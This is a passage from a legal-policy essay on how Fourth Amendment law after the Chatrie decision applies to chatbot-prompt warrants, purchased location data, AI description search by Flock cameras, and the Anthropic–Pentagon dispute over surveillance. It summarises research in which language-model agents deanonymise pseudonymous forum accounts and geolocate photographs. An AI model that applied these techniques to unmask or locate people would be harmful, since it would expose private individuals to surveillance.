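Police can ask the same question of a company that runs an AI chatbot. The Brennan Center for Justice, the Center for Democracy & Technology and other groups raised this in their brief to the Supreme Court. As Resch describes it, the brief cited reports that the Department of Homeland Security had ordered OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, to share user data in connection with prompts, the requests users type. It also cited warrants to identify people who had watched particular YouTube videos. These demands had barely appeared in public records by spring 2026, so there is little case law about them.

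The groups argued that prompts can reveal much more than search terms, because people may explain their circumstances and worries in a long exchange with a chatbot. Under *Chatrie* this helps the user's case, since a saved chatbot conversation is at least as much like a personal journal as Location History was. The objection that the user wanted the company to process the words applies to chatbot prompts as it does to searches.

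How many people such a warrant would reach depends heavily on how the police word it. If investigators already have the exact text of a long prompt, perhaps because a suspect showed it to someone, that text will probably match one account. This is closer to a suspect-first search, since the police already know that one person did something relevant and lack only the name. But a warrant for everyone who had asked a chatbot about a certain poison could reach students, novelists and worried parents.

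### Location data that agencies buy

Many phone apps get permission to use the phone's location, and some pass the coordinates to advertising companies. They can do this through code that an advertising firm supplies and the developer builds into the app, or through the automated auctions that decide which ad a person sees. An auction sends the person's location to hundreds of potential advertisers within milliseconds, along with an advertising identifier, a code that stands for the phone. Data brokers collect this information and sell it to marketers, surveillance contractors and government agencies.

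Contractors then turn the data into search tools. Fog Reveal, from the Virginia company Fog Data Science, lets police list the devices seen in an area or follow one device over time. A subscription has cost less than $10,000 a year, which even a small department can afford. A 2022 Associated Press investigation found that the company had contracts with nearly two dozen agencies and that court records rarely, if ever, mentioned the tool. In late 2024 reporters found that the company was asking police for the locations of suspects' doctors' and lawyers' offices so it could look for the suspects' phones there. Kagan used such visits as examples of what people expect to keep private.

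Federal agencies have used similar tools. Customs and Border Protection had access to commercial location databases from December 2018 to September 2023, and says it still uses data it kept from that period. In a privacy assessment that the news site 404 Media obtained and reported on in March 2026, the agency described some of its searches as "geofences". In 2025 Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) gave the surveillance company Penlink a no-bid contract that included licences for Webloc, which lets agents draw a boundary on a map and see which devices were inside it. In March 2026 Kash Patel, the FBI director, confirmed to Congress that the Justice Department buys commercially available data for law enforcement, though Resch, describing the testimony, does not say how much of that data concerns location.

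In March 2026, more than 70 Democratic members of Congress asked the inspector general of the Department of Homeland Security to investigate ICE's data purchases. They wrote that his office had found in 2023 that three of the department's agencies broke federal law in buying and using location data. In its public summary, the office had made the milder criticism that the agencies had not followed privacy policies or written adequate ones. One employee had used the data to track coworkers.

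The purchased data is worse than what Google had. No vendor covers all phones, and the data typically arrives 18 to 24 hours late and is often less precise. An agency that finds no match has therefore learned little. A match produces an advertising identifier without a name, but a device that spends every night at the same house is easy to connect to a person. The defence expert in Midlothian explained this about Google's anonymised records.

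### Does a purchase need a warrant?

The government argues that the Fourth Amendment applies when it forces a company to hand over data, not when it buys data that a company is willing to sell. On this view, an agent with a Webloc subscription is in the same position as an advertiser with one. Resch cites a 2024 analysis on the legal site Lawfare suggesting that a purchase may not count as government action that the Fourth Amendment restrains. Sellers add that users agreed to the collection in the apps' terms. As of spring 2026, no appellate court had settled the question.

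*Chatrie* undermines the argument about consent. Google asked people directly whether to save their location, and the Court still held that they had not shared it in the relevant sense. Someone who lets a weather app see their location has agreed to much less. Customs and Border Protection conceded in its assessment that people might not have known that vendors collect and sell this data, or how to opt out. In January 2025 the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, finalised an order against the broker Gravy Analytics and its affiliate Venntel after alleging that they had not taken reasonable steps to check that people had consented. Venntel has supplied data to both the department and Fog.

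The argument about compulsion is harder to answer, and the text of the opinion can support either side. In one passage, the Court said that police intrude on a person's privacy when they "demand the information". In others, it said that the search took place when they "gained access to" or "acquire" it. An agency that buys data acquires it without demanding it. The case concerned a warrant served on Google, so the justices probably did not choose these words with purchases in mind. ZwillGen's *Supreme Court Holds Geofence Warrants Are Fourth Amendment Searches* (2026) reads the clear holding as a rule about compelling production. The law firm lists as an open question what kind of consent is needed to share location data, especially where companies want to make money from it.

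The suggestion that there is no government action seems weak for a tool such as Webloc, because a government agent draws the boundary, chooses the hours and reads the results, whoever collected the data. The government's better argument is that the data is on sale. It is harder to claim that society regards a fact as private when an app sends it to hundreds of bidders and any company can buy it. The counterargument is that most phone owners do not know this, and in *Carpenter* the Court protected records that most people did not know existed.

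Courts may not get many chances to rule on data purchases. A defendant can challenge a purchase only if he learns about it, and police who use purchased data to find a lead can often build the rest of the case from other evidence. When police get a warrant, there is at least an application on file.

### How much protection each kind of data has now

| Data | Is obtaining it a search? | What police need in practice |
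|---|---|---|
| Location records that police demand from a company | Yes, since *Chatrie* | A warrant, except in emergencies. What a valid geofence warrant must contain is unsettled, and the Fifth Circuit accepts none. |
| Tower dumps | Trial courts disagree, but *Chatrie* makes "yes" much likelier | Usually a warrant. Judge Reeves would approve none, while a Chicago magistrate approved one with conditions. |
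| Search terms | Yes under Colorado's constitution. Three Pennsylvania justices said no. | Police used warrants in both states' leading cases |
| Chatbot prompts | No settled law | Depends on the company and the court. Few demands are public. |
| Location data that agencies buy | No appellate ruling as of spring 2026 | A contract with a vendor |

How strict the rules are has little to do with how much the data reveals. A tower dump may place a phone only within a square mile or more, yet Judge Reeves refused the FBI one even for phones that had been near two crime scenes. An agency with a Webloc licence could draw a boundary around the same streets and look at individual phones without asking a judge, and no appellate court has forbidden this.

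The most immediate change may concern court orders that fall short of a warrant. The Stored Communications Act of 1986 lets investigators get many records with such an order, which does not require probable cause. ZwillGen expects that these orders may no longer be enough for some kinds of sensitive data. Tower dumps are an obvious candidate. Verizon's count of tower dumps combines warrants with court orders, so it does not show how many a judge approved on probable cause.

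## What can police search for once AI reads the records?

Tower dumps and geofences need no AI, though reverse searching is often described as a product of AI surveillance. A phone carrier stores each connection as a table row listing the phone, the tower and the time. To answer a tower dump request, someone filters the table for one tower and one hour. Google's geofence scan took more computing, but it only repeated a simple geometry calculation, whether a point lies inside a circle, a great many times. Finding phones that were near several crime scenes, as the FBI wanted to do in Mississippi, only requires comparing lists.

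Security Boulevard's *Mass Data, Mass Surveillance, and the Erosion of Particularity*, a commentary from before the *Chatrie* decision, argues that AI collapses the difference between targeted and untargeted searches, since the government can collect data in bulk and use algorithms to find patterns later. But police could already run untargeted searches of location data without AI. Detective Hylton did not know whom he was looking for, and he found Chatrie with a circle on a map, a time window and several emails to Google. The argument is stronger for video, photographs and free text, which are not organized into searchable fields. Until recently, police could search most of this material only by having someone watch or read it.

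Licence-plate readers fall somewhere in between. The technology emerged in the 1970s, according to ASIS International, an association of security professionals. It turns a photograph of a plate into text that police can check against lists of stolen cars. The software that reads the image fills in columns that someone chose in advance. The City of Raleigh's *How Does Raleigh Use Flock Cameras?* lists only a handful, including the car's make and colour. An officer can search for red Ford Explorers, but not for one with a dog in the back unless someone has added a column for dogs.

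Newer systems remove that limit. Jalopnik's *Surprise, Surprise* quotes one search that Flock advertises, "red pickup truck with a dog in the bed".

### How similarity search works

These systems use a model that turns each stored image or passage of text into a long list of numbers, called an embedding. Developers train the model on matching pairs, such as photographs and their captions, until the items in a pair get similar lists and unrelated items get different ones. People usually can't interpret the individual numbers. When an officer types a description, a model turns it into a list of the same length, and the system looks for the stored lists most similar to it.

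Suppose the query "man in an orange vest" becomes the list (0.6, 0.8, 0.0). Real lists are longer, with hundreds of numbers or more. To compare this list with another, the system multiplies the two position by position and adds up the results. A higher total means a closer match.

| Stored image | Its list | Calculation | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Man in an orange vest beside a road | (0.5, 0.8, 0.3) | 0.30 + 0.64 + 0.00 | 0.94 |
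| Woman in an orange dress | (0.1, 0.9, 0.4) | 0.06 + 0.72 + 0.00 | 0.78 |
| White van | (0.0, 0.1, 1.0) | 0.00 + 0.08 + 0.00 | 0.08 |

The woman scores fairly high because of the colour. The scores rank the images but do not mark any as correct.

This matters most when the person police are looking for isn't in the file. Suppose police compare a picture of a robber with 5,000 arrest photographs, and the system shows them the ten faces with the highest scores. If the robber's photograph is in the file, he might score 0.83, followed by nine strangers who score between 0.66 and 0.58. If he has never been arrested, the list contains the same nine strangers and a tenth who scores 0.57. The officer sees ten faces either way, because the system shows the ten highest scores however low they are.

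A minimum score helps. With a threshold of 0.75, the first search correctly returns only the robber and the second correctly returns nobody. But a blurred picture from a ceiling camera might reduce the robber's score to 0.62. The threshold would then exclude him, and without it he would be somewhere in the middle of a list of strangers. Whoever sets the threshold has to choose between the risk of missing the right person and the risk of returning the wrong people.

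In *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026) ask their software to name the best match if the person is in the collection and to give no answer if not.

### Systems already in use

Face search uses the same method, with a model trained to produce similar lists for photographs of the same person. It is one of four kinds of system that go beyond looking up a known name or plate.

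| Kind | What goes in | What the system searches | What comes out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Face search | A photograph of a face | Pictures scraped from the web, or arrest, licence and border photographs | Similar faces in order, often with names or links |
| Vehicle and video search | A description in ordinary words | Plate-reader images and video feeds | Images that resemble the description, and alerts about later ones |
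| Merged records | A person, a place or a vehicle | Police, immigration, public and commercial records | A combined profile, or a list of people |
| Behavioural flagging | Rules about suspicious behaviour | Records of a whole population's daily life | Names for officers to investigate |

The FBI and many state police forces have for years used face recognition to compare pictures of unknown suspects with arrest photographs, and some states also let them search driving-licence photographs. Clearview AI, an American company, has scraped billions of pictures from social media and other websites. Police upload a photograph and get back similar faces with links to the pages where they appeared. ICE agents have a phone app called Mobile Fortify, according to internal emails that journalists obtained in 2025. An agent points the phone at someone in the street, and the app compares the face with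 photographs the government holds, including pictures of travellers at the border.

**Vehicles and video.** FreeForm is Flock Safety's plain-language search tool. According to its product page, *Flock FreeForm*, a user can type "man in blue shirt and cowboy hat" and see matches from any video feed connected to the system. Vehicle searches also cover the plate readers, and searches can include cameras that agencies, businesses or campuses have agreed to share. The page quotes an operator at the Elk Grove police department who sometimes had to look through 6,000 results for one car and now gets three. Flock chose this customer endorsement, and the time saved is only useful if the right car is among the three.

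404 Media's *How Cops Use Flock to Track People, Not Cars* found that police had used FreeForm to look for people at least hundreds of times, sometimes across many hundreds of cameras, with descriptions such as "heavy-set male with a black and white hat". Some searches mentioned race or signs of a person's politics. Jalopnik quotes one that began "white woman wearing grey shirt, blonde hair". Hundreds of searches is few compared with the millions in Flock's audit logs, but it is a minimum.

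Flock says that FreeForm does not use facial recognition, and the product page lists moderation tools, access controls and audit logs. A search without a face or a plate finds everyone who roughly fits the description, so a search for a man in an orange vest near a building site is likely to return many people.

Officers can also ask FreeForm to alert them when a camera records something that may match a description, so they don't have to watch the feeds. Unlike a geofence warrant, which covers a past hour, an alert applies the description to everyone who walks past from then on. In August 2025 Flock announced another tool, Flock Intelligence, which takes questions in ordinary language and brings up a few dozen relevant images in seconds, according to Bloomberg Law's *Controversial Surveillance Startup Flock Adds AI to Police Tech* (2025).

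**Merged records.** Police records usually sit in separate systems that weren't designed to work together. Flock's Nova combines its camera data with police dispatch logs, case records and material from open sources, according to a product description published by Stirm Group. Agencies can also choose to share dispatch and case records with each other. According to Wikipedia, Flock was developing Nova in May 2025 to include information from data breaches. After the plan became public, the company said that Nova would not supply such data.

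Immigration enforcement has similar tools. In April 2025 ICE gave the data company Palantir a contract worth about $30 million for ImmigrationOS, a system to help it choose people to deport and track who has left. In January 2026 journalists described another Palantir tool for ICE, called ELITE, which shows agents a map of possible targets, with a file on each person and a score for how likely their address is to be current. This is a reverse search because an agent can start with a neighbourhood and get names, although nobody has to report a crime first.

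Even without AI, ordinary database software can merge two tables that share a number plate or a date of birth. AI helps more when the link is in an officer's written notes, or when two agencies have spelled a name differently.

**Behaviour.** The best-documented system that searches a population by its behaviour is China's Integrated Joint Operations Platform, which police use in Xinjiang. Human Rights Watch obtained a copy of the platform's police app, reverse-engineered it with a security firm, and published the results in *China's Algorithms of Repression* (2019). The platform drew on checkpoints, cameras, phones and information that officers collected on home visits. It flagged people for using an unusual amount of electricity, for avoiding their neighbours, or because their phone had dropped off the network. The app then sent officers instructions to investigate these people and report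 back. In 2020 the group described a leaked list of more than 2,000 people from Aksu, a prefecture in Xinjiang. The authorities had detained them after the platform flagged them, though most had done nothing unlawful.

Very little of this seems to depend on advanced AI. A rule that sends an officer to any house whose meter passes a certain reading needs only one comparison per house. AI probably matters more in collecting the data, for instance where cameras use facial recognition to identify passers-by. The most coercive of these systems therefore seems to depend more on how much data the state collected, and on its willingness to detain people, than on sophisticated analysis. However, the evidence is several years old and is little guide to how the platform works now.

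### Matching accounts and locating photographs

Lermen and colleagues tested whether language models could identify the people behind pseudonymous accounts. They chose 338 users of Hacker News, a technology forum, whose identities were known because they had linked to their LinkedIn profiles. The researchers summarised each person's posts, removed names, links and other direct identifiers, and gave the summaries to an AI agent that could search the web.

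The agent correctly named 226 people, or 67 per cent. It named 25 wrongly and gave no answer for nearly all the others. Each attempt cost one to four dollars, and the researchers estimate that a human investigator might need hours to do the same work.

They also tested the agent on people whose identities were meant to be hidden. Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, had published partly redacted interviews with 125 scientists about how they use AI. The agent examined 33 who had discussed their past research. It appears to have identified nine correctly and two incorrectly, and it gave no name for the other 22. These figures are less certain because the researchers had to check the matches by hand.

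Other tests matched one large collection of profiles against another. When the researchers tuned the system to 99 per cent precision, meaning that 99 per cent of its guesses were right, it linked 45.1 per cent of the Hacker News accounts to the correct LinkedIn profile. An adapted version of an older, non-AI technique linked 0.1 per cent. Similarity search by itself linked only 4.4 per cent, so most of the gain came from having a language model reason about the closest candidates. In a harder test, linking Reddit users across different film discussion groups, the system correctly linked only 2.8 per cent at the same precision.

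Results would probably be worse on real targets. People who link to their own LinkedIn profile are not trying very hard to hide, and the researchers acknowledge that the profiles they edited were much easier to identify than most pseudonymous accounts. In most of the tests, every person also had a true match in the collection. Police cannot assume that, and if few of the people they want are in the collection, a larger share of the guesses will be wrong.

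However, the models used clues that a skilled investigator would also notice, and the researchers think the main change is the cost. This seems right, and it matters especially for reverse searches. An investigator who spends a day on each account will choose a handful, but at a few dollars per account an agency could try everyone who posted in a forum. Models have also improved since the study appeared in February 2026.

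Photographs can also reveal a location, from which police could start another search. *Assessing the Geolocation Capabilities, Limitations and Societal Risks of Generative Vision-Language Models* (Grainge, Waheed and colleagues, 2025) tested 25 models that process both images and text on four sets of pictures. The models did poorly on generic street views but reached 61 per cent accuracy on images like those people post on social media. *AI Knows Where You Are* (Wang, Shao and Kim, 2025) used street views from South Korea and found that adding a caption with some context improved accuracy substantially. The kind of input made more difference than the size of the model. The guesses also leaned towards core cities, so people in provincial towns may be harder to find, and wrong guesses are more likely to land in a city.

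The review *Evaluation of Geolocation Capabilities of Multimodal Large Language Models* (2025) describes a study in which OpenAI's o3 model located privacy-sensitive photographs far more accurately than non-experts did. *GEO-Detective* (2025) cites earlier research in which models inferred home addresses from everyday photographs, and notes that a conversation with several turns often reveals more than a single question.

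Researchers did all of this work on test material, and none of these studies documents police using the techniques. But the techniques would be easy for police to adopt, because the agent that Lermen and colleagues tested ran on publicly available models.

### The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon

In 2026 Anthropic and the US Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, had a public dispute over how the government could use such models. The department wanted to use Claude for any lawful purpose, while Anthropic wanted to rule out mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons.

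The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) sets out the undisputed facts. Defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024 under contractual terms that always prohibited both uses. Anthropic could not enforce the prohibition technically or directly see how the department used the model. In autumn 2025 the department asked the company to drop all its restrictions and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of them but kept these two.

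Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (2026) that current law lets the government buy detailed records of Americans' movements, web browsing and associations without a warrant. Each record may be harmless by itself, he wrote, but powerful AI could combine them into a full picture of anyone's life, automatically and on a huge scale. He supported using AI for lawful foreign intelligence. According to the court, he had also warned the department by email that Claude might collect more about Americans than its user intended.

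The Pentagon's chief spokesman, Sean Parnell, wrote that the military had "no interest" in using AI for mass surveillance of Americans, which he said was illegal, according to Associated Press' *Anthropic CEO says it 'cannot in good conscience accede' to Pentagon's demands* (2026). Emil Michael, the undersecretary who led the talks, told Pirate Wires that "we're not the FBI" and that domestic surveillance was not the department's business. He said in CBS News' *Pentagon official on Anthropic AI feud* that the department had offered to acknowledge in writing the federal laws that restrict the military from surveilling Americans. Anthropic replied that the new wording came with legal language that would let the department disregard the safeguards whenever it liked.

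The two sides probably meant different things by "mass surveillance". An article on Lawfare points out that the phrase is not a term in American surveillance law, and that some forms of mass surveillance are legal, such as filming everyone who approaches the Pentagon and checking their faces against pictures of known terrorists. Emelia Probasco of Georgetown University told Scientific American that many lawyers were working out how to interpret the phrase "illegal surveillance of Americans". If mass surveillance means only what is already illegal, Parnell's assurance was easy to give and would not cover the purchases Amodei described, which he objected to because they are legal.

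Michael later came closer to the real disagreement when he said on a podcast that Anthropic "didn't want us to bulk-collect public information on people" with its AI, according to SecurityWeek's *Pentagon's Chief Tech Officer Says He Clashed With AI Company Anthropic*. People briefed on the talks similarly told reporters that the Pentagon wanted to be able to analyse commercial data on Americans, such as location and browsing records. They said Anthropic was willing to let the National Security Agency use Claude on material collected under the foreign intelligence surveillance law, but wanted a binding promise about the commercial data.

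The Pentagon had a better argument about who should decide. Michael said one private company could not be allowed to set the military's rules, and he told Breaking Defense (2026) that the country's surveillance laws had been through the democratic process. Anthropic's restriction was also a fragile safeguard because it bound only one supplier. Michael said Google, OpenAI and xAI had accepted the department's terms. Amodei himself thought Congress should settle the question in the long run. He said neither legislation nor the courts' reading of the Fourth Amendment had caught up, as quoted in *Anthropic clash with Pentagon fuels government surveillance fears* (2026). He said so in March, before *Chatrie*, which left open whether agencies can buy location records.

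On 27 February President Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth said he was directing his department to designate the company a supply chain risk. The formal designations, under two different laws, followed in early March. In August Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its criticism. But in September the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one, according to Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). The majority thought it reasonable to worry that a model with too many constraints might shut down during a military operation. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, and it was still pending in November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's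 *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. These cases concern how the government may treat a supplier, so they are unlikely to settle what it may do with data it buys.

Neither side has published evidence that the Pentagon has used Claude to compile profiles of Americans, and Anthropic said the protections it wanted were not a response to existing uses of the model. The danger Amodei described is therefore a forecast, but several of the capabilities behind it already exist. Agencies buy location data, Palantir has built tools that gather a person's records into one file for ICE, and Lermen and colleagues have shown that a language model can connect scattered pieces of text to a name for a few dollars. There is no public record of an agency combining these capabilities and using them on people it had no prior interest in.

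## What happens to particularity when a query can describe almost anything?

The geofence warrant in Midlothian limited the search to a circle with a 150-metre radius and a one-hour window, and it set a fixed sequence of steps for getting more data. The wording of the later steps was loose, but the circle and the hour were exact. Anyone with Google's records and a copy of the warrant could have identified the same 19 users. Google's location estimates might be wrong, but deciding whether a point lay inside the circle required no interpretation.

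Now suppose the police had asked a video search system for "a man who looks nervous near the bank". These words do not settle who fits them, though they may sound more specific than a circle on a map. Someone can look nervous because he is late for a train. An image counts as a match if its similarity score reaches a threshold that someone has set. In the earlier search for a man in an orange vest, a woman in an orange dress scored 0.78, so she would match at a threshold of 0.75 but not at 0.80. The supplier might also install a new model the following week, and the same query would then return different people. A judge who approved the query would not know which people it would return.

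In June the Supreme Court repeated that the particularity requirement keeps a search "carefully tailored to its justifications". The usual tests of that tailoring are area and time, which suit a query about where phones were. They help less with a query about how someone looked, and a request for "whoever probably did this" does not itself include an area or period.

Federal rules allow an arrest warrant without a name if the description identifies the person with reasonable certainty, and prosecutors have obtained warrants for a "John Doe" with a particular DNA profile. Two competent laboratories should agree on whether a sample fits the profile, and hardly anyone else in the world will fit it. A video search for people who look nervous is much less particular, because a great many people could fit that description and two search systems might well disagree about who does.

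### Three draft warrants for one robbery

The Midlothian robber wore a fisherman's hat and a traffic vest, as Matthew Tokson recounted on Dorf on Law. He seemed to be talking on a phone, and he may have escaped in a blue Buick LaCrosse. Suppose the police could have drafted a warrant based on any of these details and served it on whoever held the records.

- **The fence.** All phones within 150 metres of the credit union between 4:20 and 5:20 p.m.
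- **The vehicle.** Every image of a blue Buick LaCrosse from plate readers and street cameras within five miles, between 4:40 and 5:40 p.m.
- **The open request.** The people most likely to have committed the robbery, in order of likelihood and with a file on each, from merged police, court, camera and commercial records.

| Draft | What a judge could check beforehand | What depends on the software | What depends on the officer |
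|---|---|---|---|
| Fence | The map, the hour, and the evidence that the robber had a phone | The estimate of each phone's position | Which phones to follow afterwards |
| Vehicle | Where the description came from, how common the car is, which cameras and hours | Whether an image counts as a blue LaCrosse | Which drivers to investigate |
| Open request | The seriousness of the crime and the list of databases | Which facts make someone a suspect, and how much each counts | How far down the list to go |

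A careful judge reviewing the vehicle warrant would start with the source of the description, which was weak in the real case because Detective Hylton's one lead about a LaCrosse came to nothing. The judge could also ask how many blue LaCrosses the state had registered nearby. The software could still mistake one model for another or read dark blue as black, but an officer can see the mistake by looking at the photograph, a check that a location estimate doesn't allow. The officer would still learn where several uninvolved drivers had been that afternoon. Adding "driven by a man in a traffic vest" would probably shorten the list, but it would bring back the problem of scores and thresholds.

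The open request is much worse. The judge would have evidence that someone robbed the credit union, but no evidence against any particular person and no stated reason why any fact in the records should point to the robber. The software would supply those reasons after the judge had signed, and might give weight to an old conviction, a debt, or a home within walking distance. Chatrie's lawyers compared the geofence to a general warrant, but the comparison fits this draft better, because the software would have the same task as the king's messengers in 1763. The police at least chose the geofence's criterion in advance, for a reason connected with the crime.

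Police could fix the draft by writing down the criteria, such as anyone within ten miles who had a blue LaCrosse registered and had bought a traffic vest in the previous month. A judge could assess this request, and might refuse it because many road workers would fit. Ordinary database software could run the search without AI. So particularity is lost mainly because the system chooses the criteria, and only partly because it searches pictures or merged files.

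The open request would search everyone's private records to form a hunch about who had the motive and the opportunity. A defender could reply that detectives have always speculated about this without a warrant, but a detective's hunch does not entitle him to open a stranger's private records.

### Can the defence find out what the software did?

If a judge cannot check the software beforehand, a defendant's lawyer might check it afterwards, but only if the prosecution discloses how the search worked. The few appeals court rulings on such disclosure involve face searches, and two of them support opposite conclusions.

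In *Lynch v. State* (2018), undercover officers in Jacksonville, Florida, bought crack cocaine from a man they did not know, and one of them photographed him with a phone. An analyst ran the photo through a face search system, which returned several candidates, including Willie Lynch. Lynch argued that the police had the wrong man and that prosecutors should have given him the other candidates' pictures. The appeals court upheld his conviction. It said he could not show that those pictures would have changed the result because he could not show that the other people resembled him, though he could hardly have shown that without seeing the pictures.

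A New Jersey appeals court took the other view in *State v. Arteaga* (2023). After a robbery, New Jersey investigators found no match for a still from surveillance video. New York police then ran their own search and suggested Francisco Arteaga, whom witnesses picked from a set of photographs. The court ordered disclosure so that he could test the search's reliability. His requests included the software's error rates, the original image and any edits to it, and the analyst's qualifications.

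The New Jersey approach seems better suited to description searches too. A face match determines whose photograph a witness sees, though prosecutors often say that the match was only a lead and that a witness or other evidence identified the defendant. For a query such as the vehicle warrant, the defence would need at least the exact wording, the threshold, the version of the model and the full candidate list. Without these, nobody can tell whether the defendant was the obvious match or the ninth of ten weak ones. Disclosure doesn't help the people on the list whom prosecutors never charge.

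### Queries that no judge sees

The three drafts assume that the police must ask somebody for the records, but police often already hold the data or subscribe to a service that does. In Norfolk, Virginia, an officer with a username and password can search the city's Flock cameras for a partial number plate or for vehicle features such as roof racks and bumper stickers. The officer can also call up every photograph that one camera took in a chosen period, in effect a small geofence for cars. Police run these searches without a warrant, according to the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Virginia's *Schmidt v. City of Norfolk* (2026). The Institute for Justice (2025), the law firm representing two drivers who sued the city, told the court that officers have "virtually unfettered access, with minimal oversight".

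Particularity is a rule about warrants, so it has no effect where courts do not require one. Courts have generally not treated it as a search when a department looks through its own files, and they have usually held that drivers have no privacy in what anyone on the street can see. An officer can therefore make a description as vague as he likes, and the only trace may be an entry in an audit log. Such queries can also cover a very large area. *Flock cameras score fourth Amendment win as courts split* (Sanders, 2026) reports that in May 2025 Texas authorities searched 83,000 cameras across the country, including in states where abortion is legal, for one woman who, they said, had given herself an abortion. The sheriff said that her family feared she would bleed to death and that officers wanted to get her to a hospital. They were looking for a known person, but an officer can also search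 the same kind of network by description.

### Recording a whole city

Police will have to show these queries to a judge only if courts hold that they are searches. The strongest precedent comes from Baltimore, where a contractor's planes photographed about 90 per cent of the city for an estimated 12 hours a day. People and cars appeared only as blurred dots, and the contractor kept the images for 45 days. In *Leaders of a Beautiful Struggle v. Baltimore Police Department* (2021), the Fourth Circuit ruled for the activists who had sued, although the city had already ended the programme because of its mixed results. A narrow majority of the full court held that accessing the images was a search and that doing so without a warrant violated the Fourth Amendment. The majority reached this conclusion despite the blurring, because police could identify people using other information. It compared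 the system to putting an ankle monitor on everyone in the city, at least when they were outdoors in daylight.

That ruling binds federal judges in Virginia, so the Norfolk drivers relied on it. The city runs 176 cameras, grouped in 75 clusters, and now generally keeps the images for 21 days. In four and a half months, the cameras photographed one driver's car about 475 times and the other's about 325 times. In January 2026, five months before *Chatrie*, Judge Mark Davis ruled for the city because he concluded that the cameras could not reconstruct the whole of a person's movements. They typically caught each driver only two or three times a day and often lost track of them for miles. The phone records in *Carpenter* had held 30 to 50 times as many points a day. He compared Norfolk's view to Baltimore's pictures with a black sheet laid over them and 75 holes punched in it, but he accepted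 that a denser network might one day cross the line.

*Chatrie* weakens the part of this reasoning that depends on the quantity of data, because two hours of location data were enough in that case. But Justice Kagan distinguished *Knotts*, the beeper case, partly because the car had been on public roads, while phones also go into private places. Norfolk can still rely on that distinction, since its cameras record only public roads.

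Trial judges have since divided along these lines. In May 2026 a deputy sheriff in Tulsa County, Oklahoma, saw Melisa Kyle's car change lanes without signalling. Because it had a California plate, he searched Flock's national database, then stopped the car and found a large quantity of methamphetamine. *Oklahoma judge’s Flock ruling shows the power of Supreme Court’s digital evidence* (Smalley, 2026) reported that Judge Sara Hill suppressed the evidence on 1 October. Relying heavily on *Chatrie*, she called the cameras "persistent, dragnet-style surveillance". She replied to the argument about public roads by saying that phones also travel through places where people can see their owners.

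That reply does not fully answer Kagan's distinction, that phones also go where nobody can see. Hill had better support in *United States v. Jones* (2012), about a GPS tracker on a car. Five justices agreed there that following a car for a long period invades its driver's privacy even on public roads, and *Chatrie* repeated the point. But her case and Norfolk differ little in the amount of data. The deputy saw more than fifty sightings over a month. At two or three a day, Norfolk's system would hold between 42 and 63 sightings of each plaintiff in 21 days. The clearest differences are that Kyle's sightings crossed several states and that a deputy had actually looked at them.

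In November, Judge Bill Lewis of Alabama refused to follow Hill in the case of a man accused of taking a minor across state lines for sex. According to Sanders, Lewis relied on the rule about public roads and said the database gives only snapshots of a car at particular moments. He also declined to speculate about what Flock's system might do later. Such restraint is normal for a court, but when a network is growing fast, it can mean that judges always rule on a smaller system than the one police are using by the time of the appeal.

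The next decisions will probably come from appeals courts. Soyfer and Frommer took the Norfolk case to the Fourth Circuit in April (*Opening Brief of Appellants*, 2026), and it was still pending in early October. The court will have to apply its own Baltimore decision together with *Chatrie*. In November, the Electronic Frontier Foundation and the ACLU filed a brief in the Sixth Circuit in *United States v. Sturdivant*, where police had used plate readers to track a suspect (Crocker, 2026, *We’re Asking an Appeals Court to Require a Warrant for ALPR Searches*). A federal appeals court in Chicago was also preparing to hear a challenge to the Illinois cameras (Bilyk, 2026, *Chicago appeals court to weigh in on fate of IL license plate*). When Law Street Media published *Federal Courts Emerge as New Battleground Over Flock Safety’s License Plate Camera*, Flock had been a defendant in 23 federal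 suits, and many other suits named only the city. Tokson (2026), in *Courts Are Striking Down Warrantless Flock Camera Use*, sees the recent cases as a sign that the cameras are unconstitutional. He wrote two weeks before the Alabama ruling, and until October nearly every court had ruled the other way.

None of these rulings settles whether police may search by description. The criminal cases began with a car or suspect the police were already investigating. In Norfolk the plaintiffs could challenge the collection of images but not searches of them, because police had never looked up their cars and seemed unlikely to. A driver who appears in the results for "blue sedan with a roof rack" will rarely find out, so that kind of search may be the slowest to reach a court.

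EPIC (2026), a privacy group that filed a brief for the Norfolk drivers, argues that police combine plate data with other data to infer identities. Judge Davis's answer was that the other techniques then reveal the private facts, not the cameras. That answer works when a detective pieces the clues together by hand. It would be much harder to apply to a system built to combine the sources, because the system itself would be the technology under challenge.

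### Does a scan that shows only matches harm anyone else?

There is a serious argument that the worry about mass searches is misplaced. The law professor Jane Bambauer calls them "filtered dragnets," which start from the details of a crime and can hold back everything about people who do not match. On this view, people lose privacy only when somebody learns something about them, so if a computer checks 500 million records and shows an officer 19, the people in the other records lose none. Police also expose innocent people when they knock on doors and question whoever looks suspicious to them, and a good filter might expose fewer. Orin Kerr reaches a similar conclusion about geofence scans, which he compares to trying a key in a lock.

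The best precedents are about drug-sniffing dogs. In *United States v. Place* (1983), the Supreme Court said that a trained dog's sniff of a traveller's luggage is not a search, because it discloses only whether the bag contains illegal drugs and does not require opening the bag. In *Illinois v. Caballes* (2005), it applied the same reasoning to a dog sniff around a car during a traffic stop. If the dog reacts, the police learn only about something the owner had no right to possess.

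Most AI queries fit only the first half of that reasoning. Software that compares files with known images of child abuse closely resembles the dog, because possessing those images is itself a crime. But driving a blue LaCrosse, wearing a traffic vest and being near a bank are all lawful, so people who match such a query lose privacy in something they were entitled to do. The dog cases therefore support the claim that a scan does not harm people who don't match, but they are of little help in deciding whether it harms people who do.

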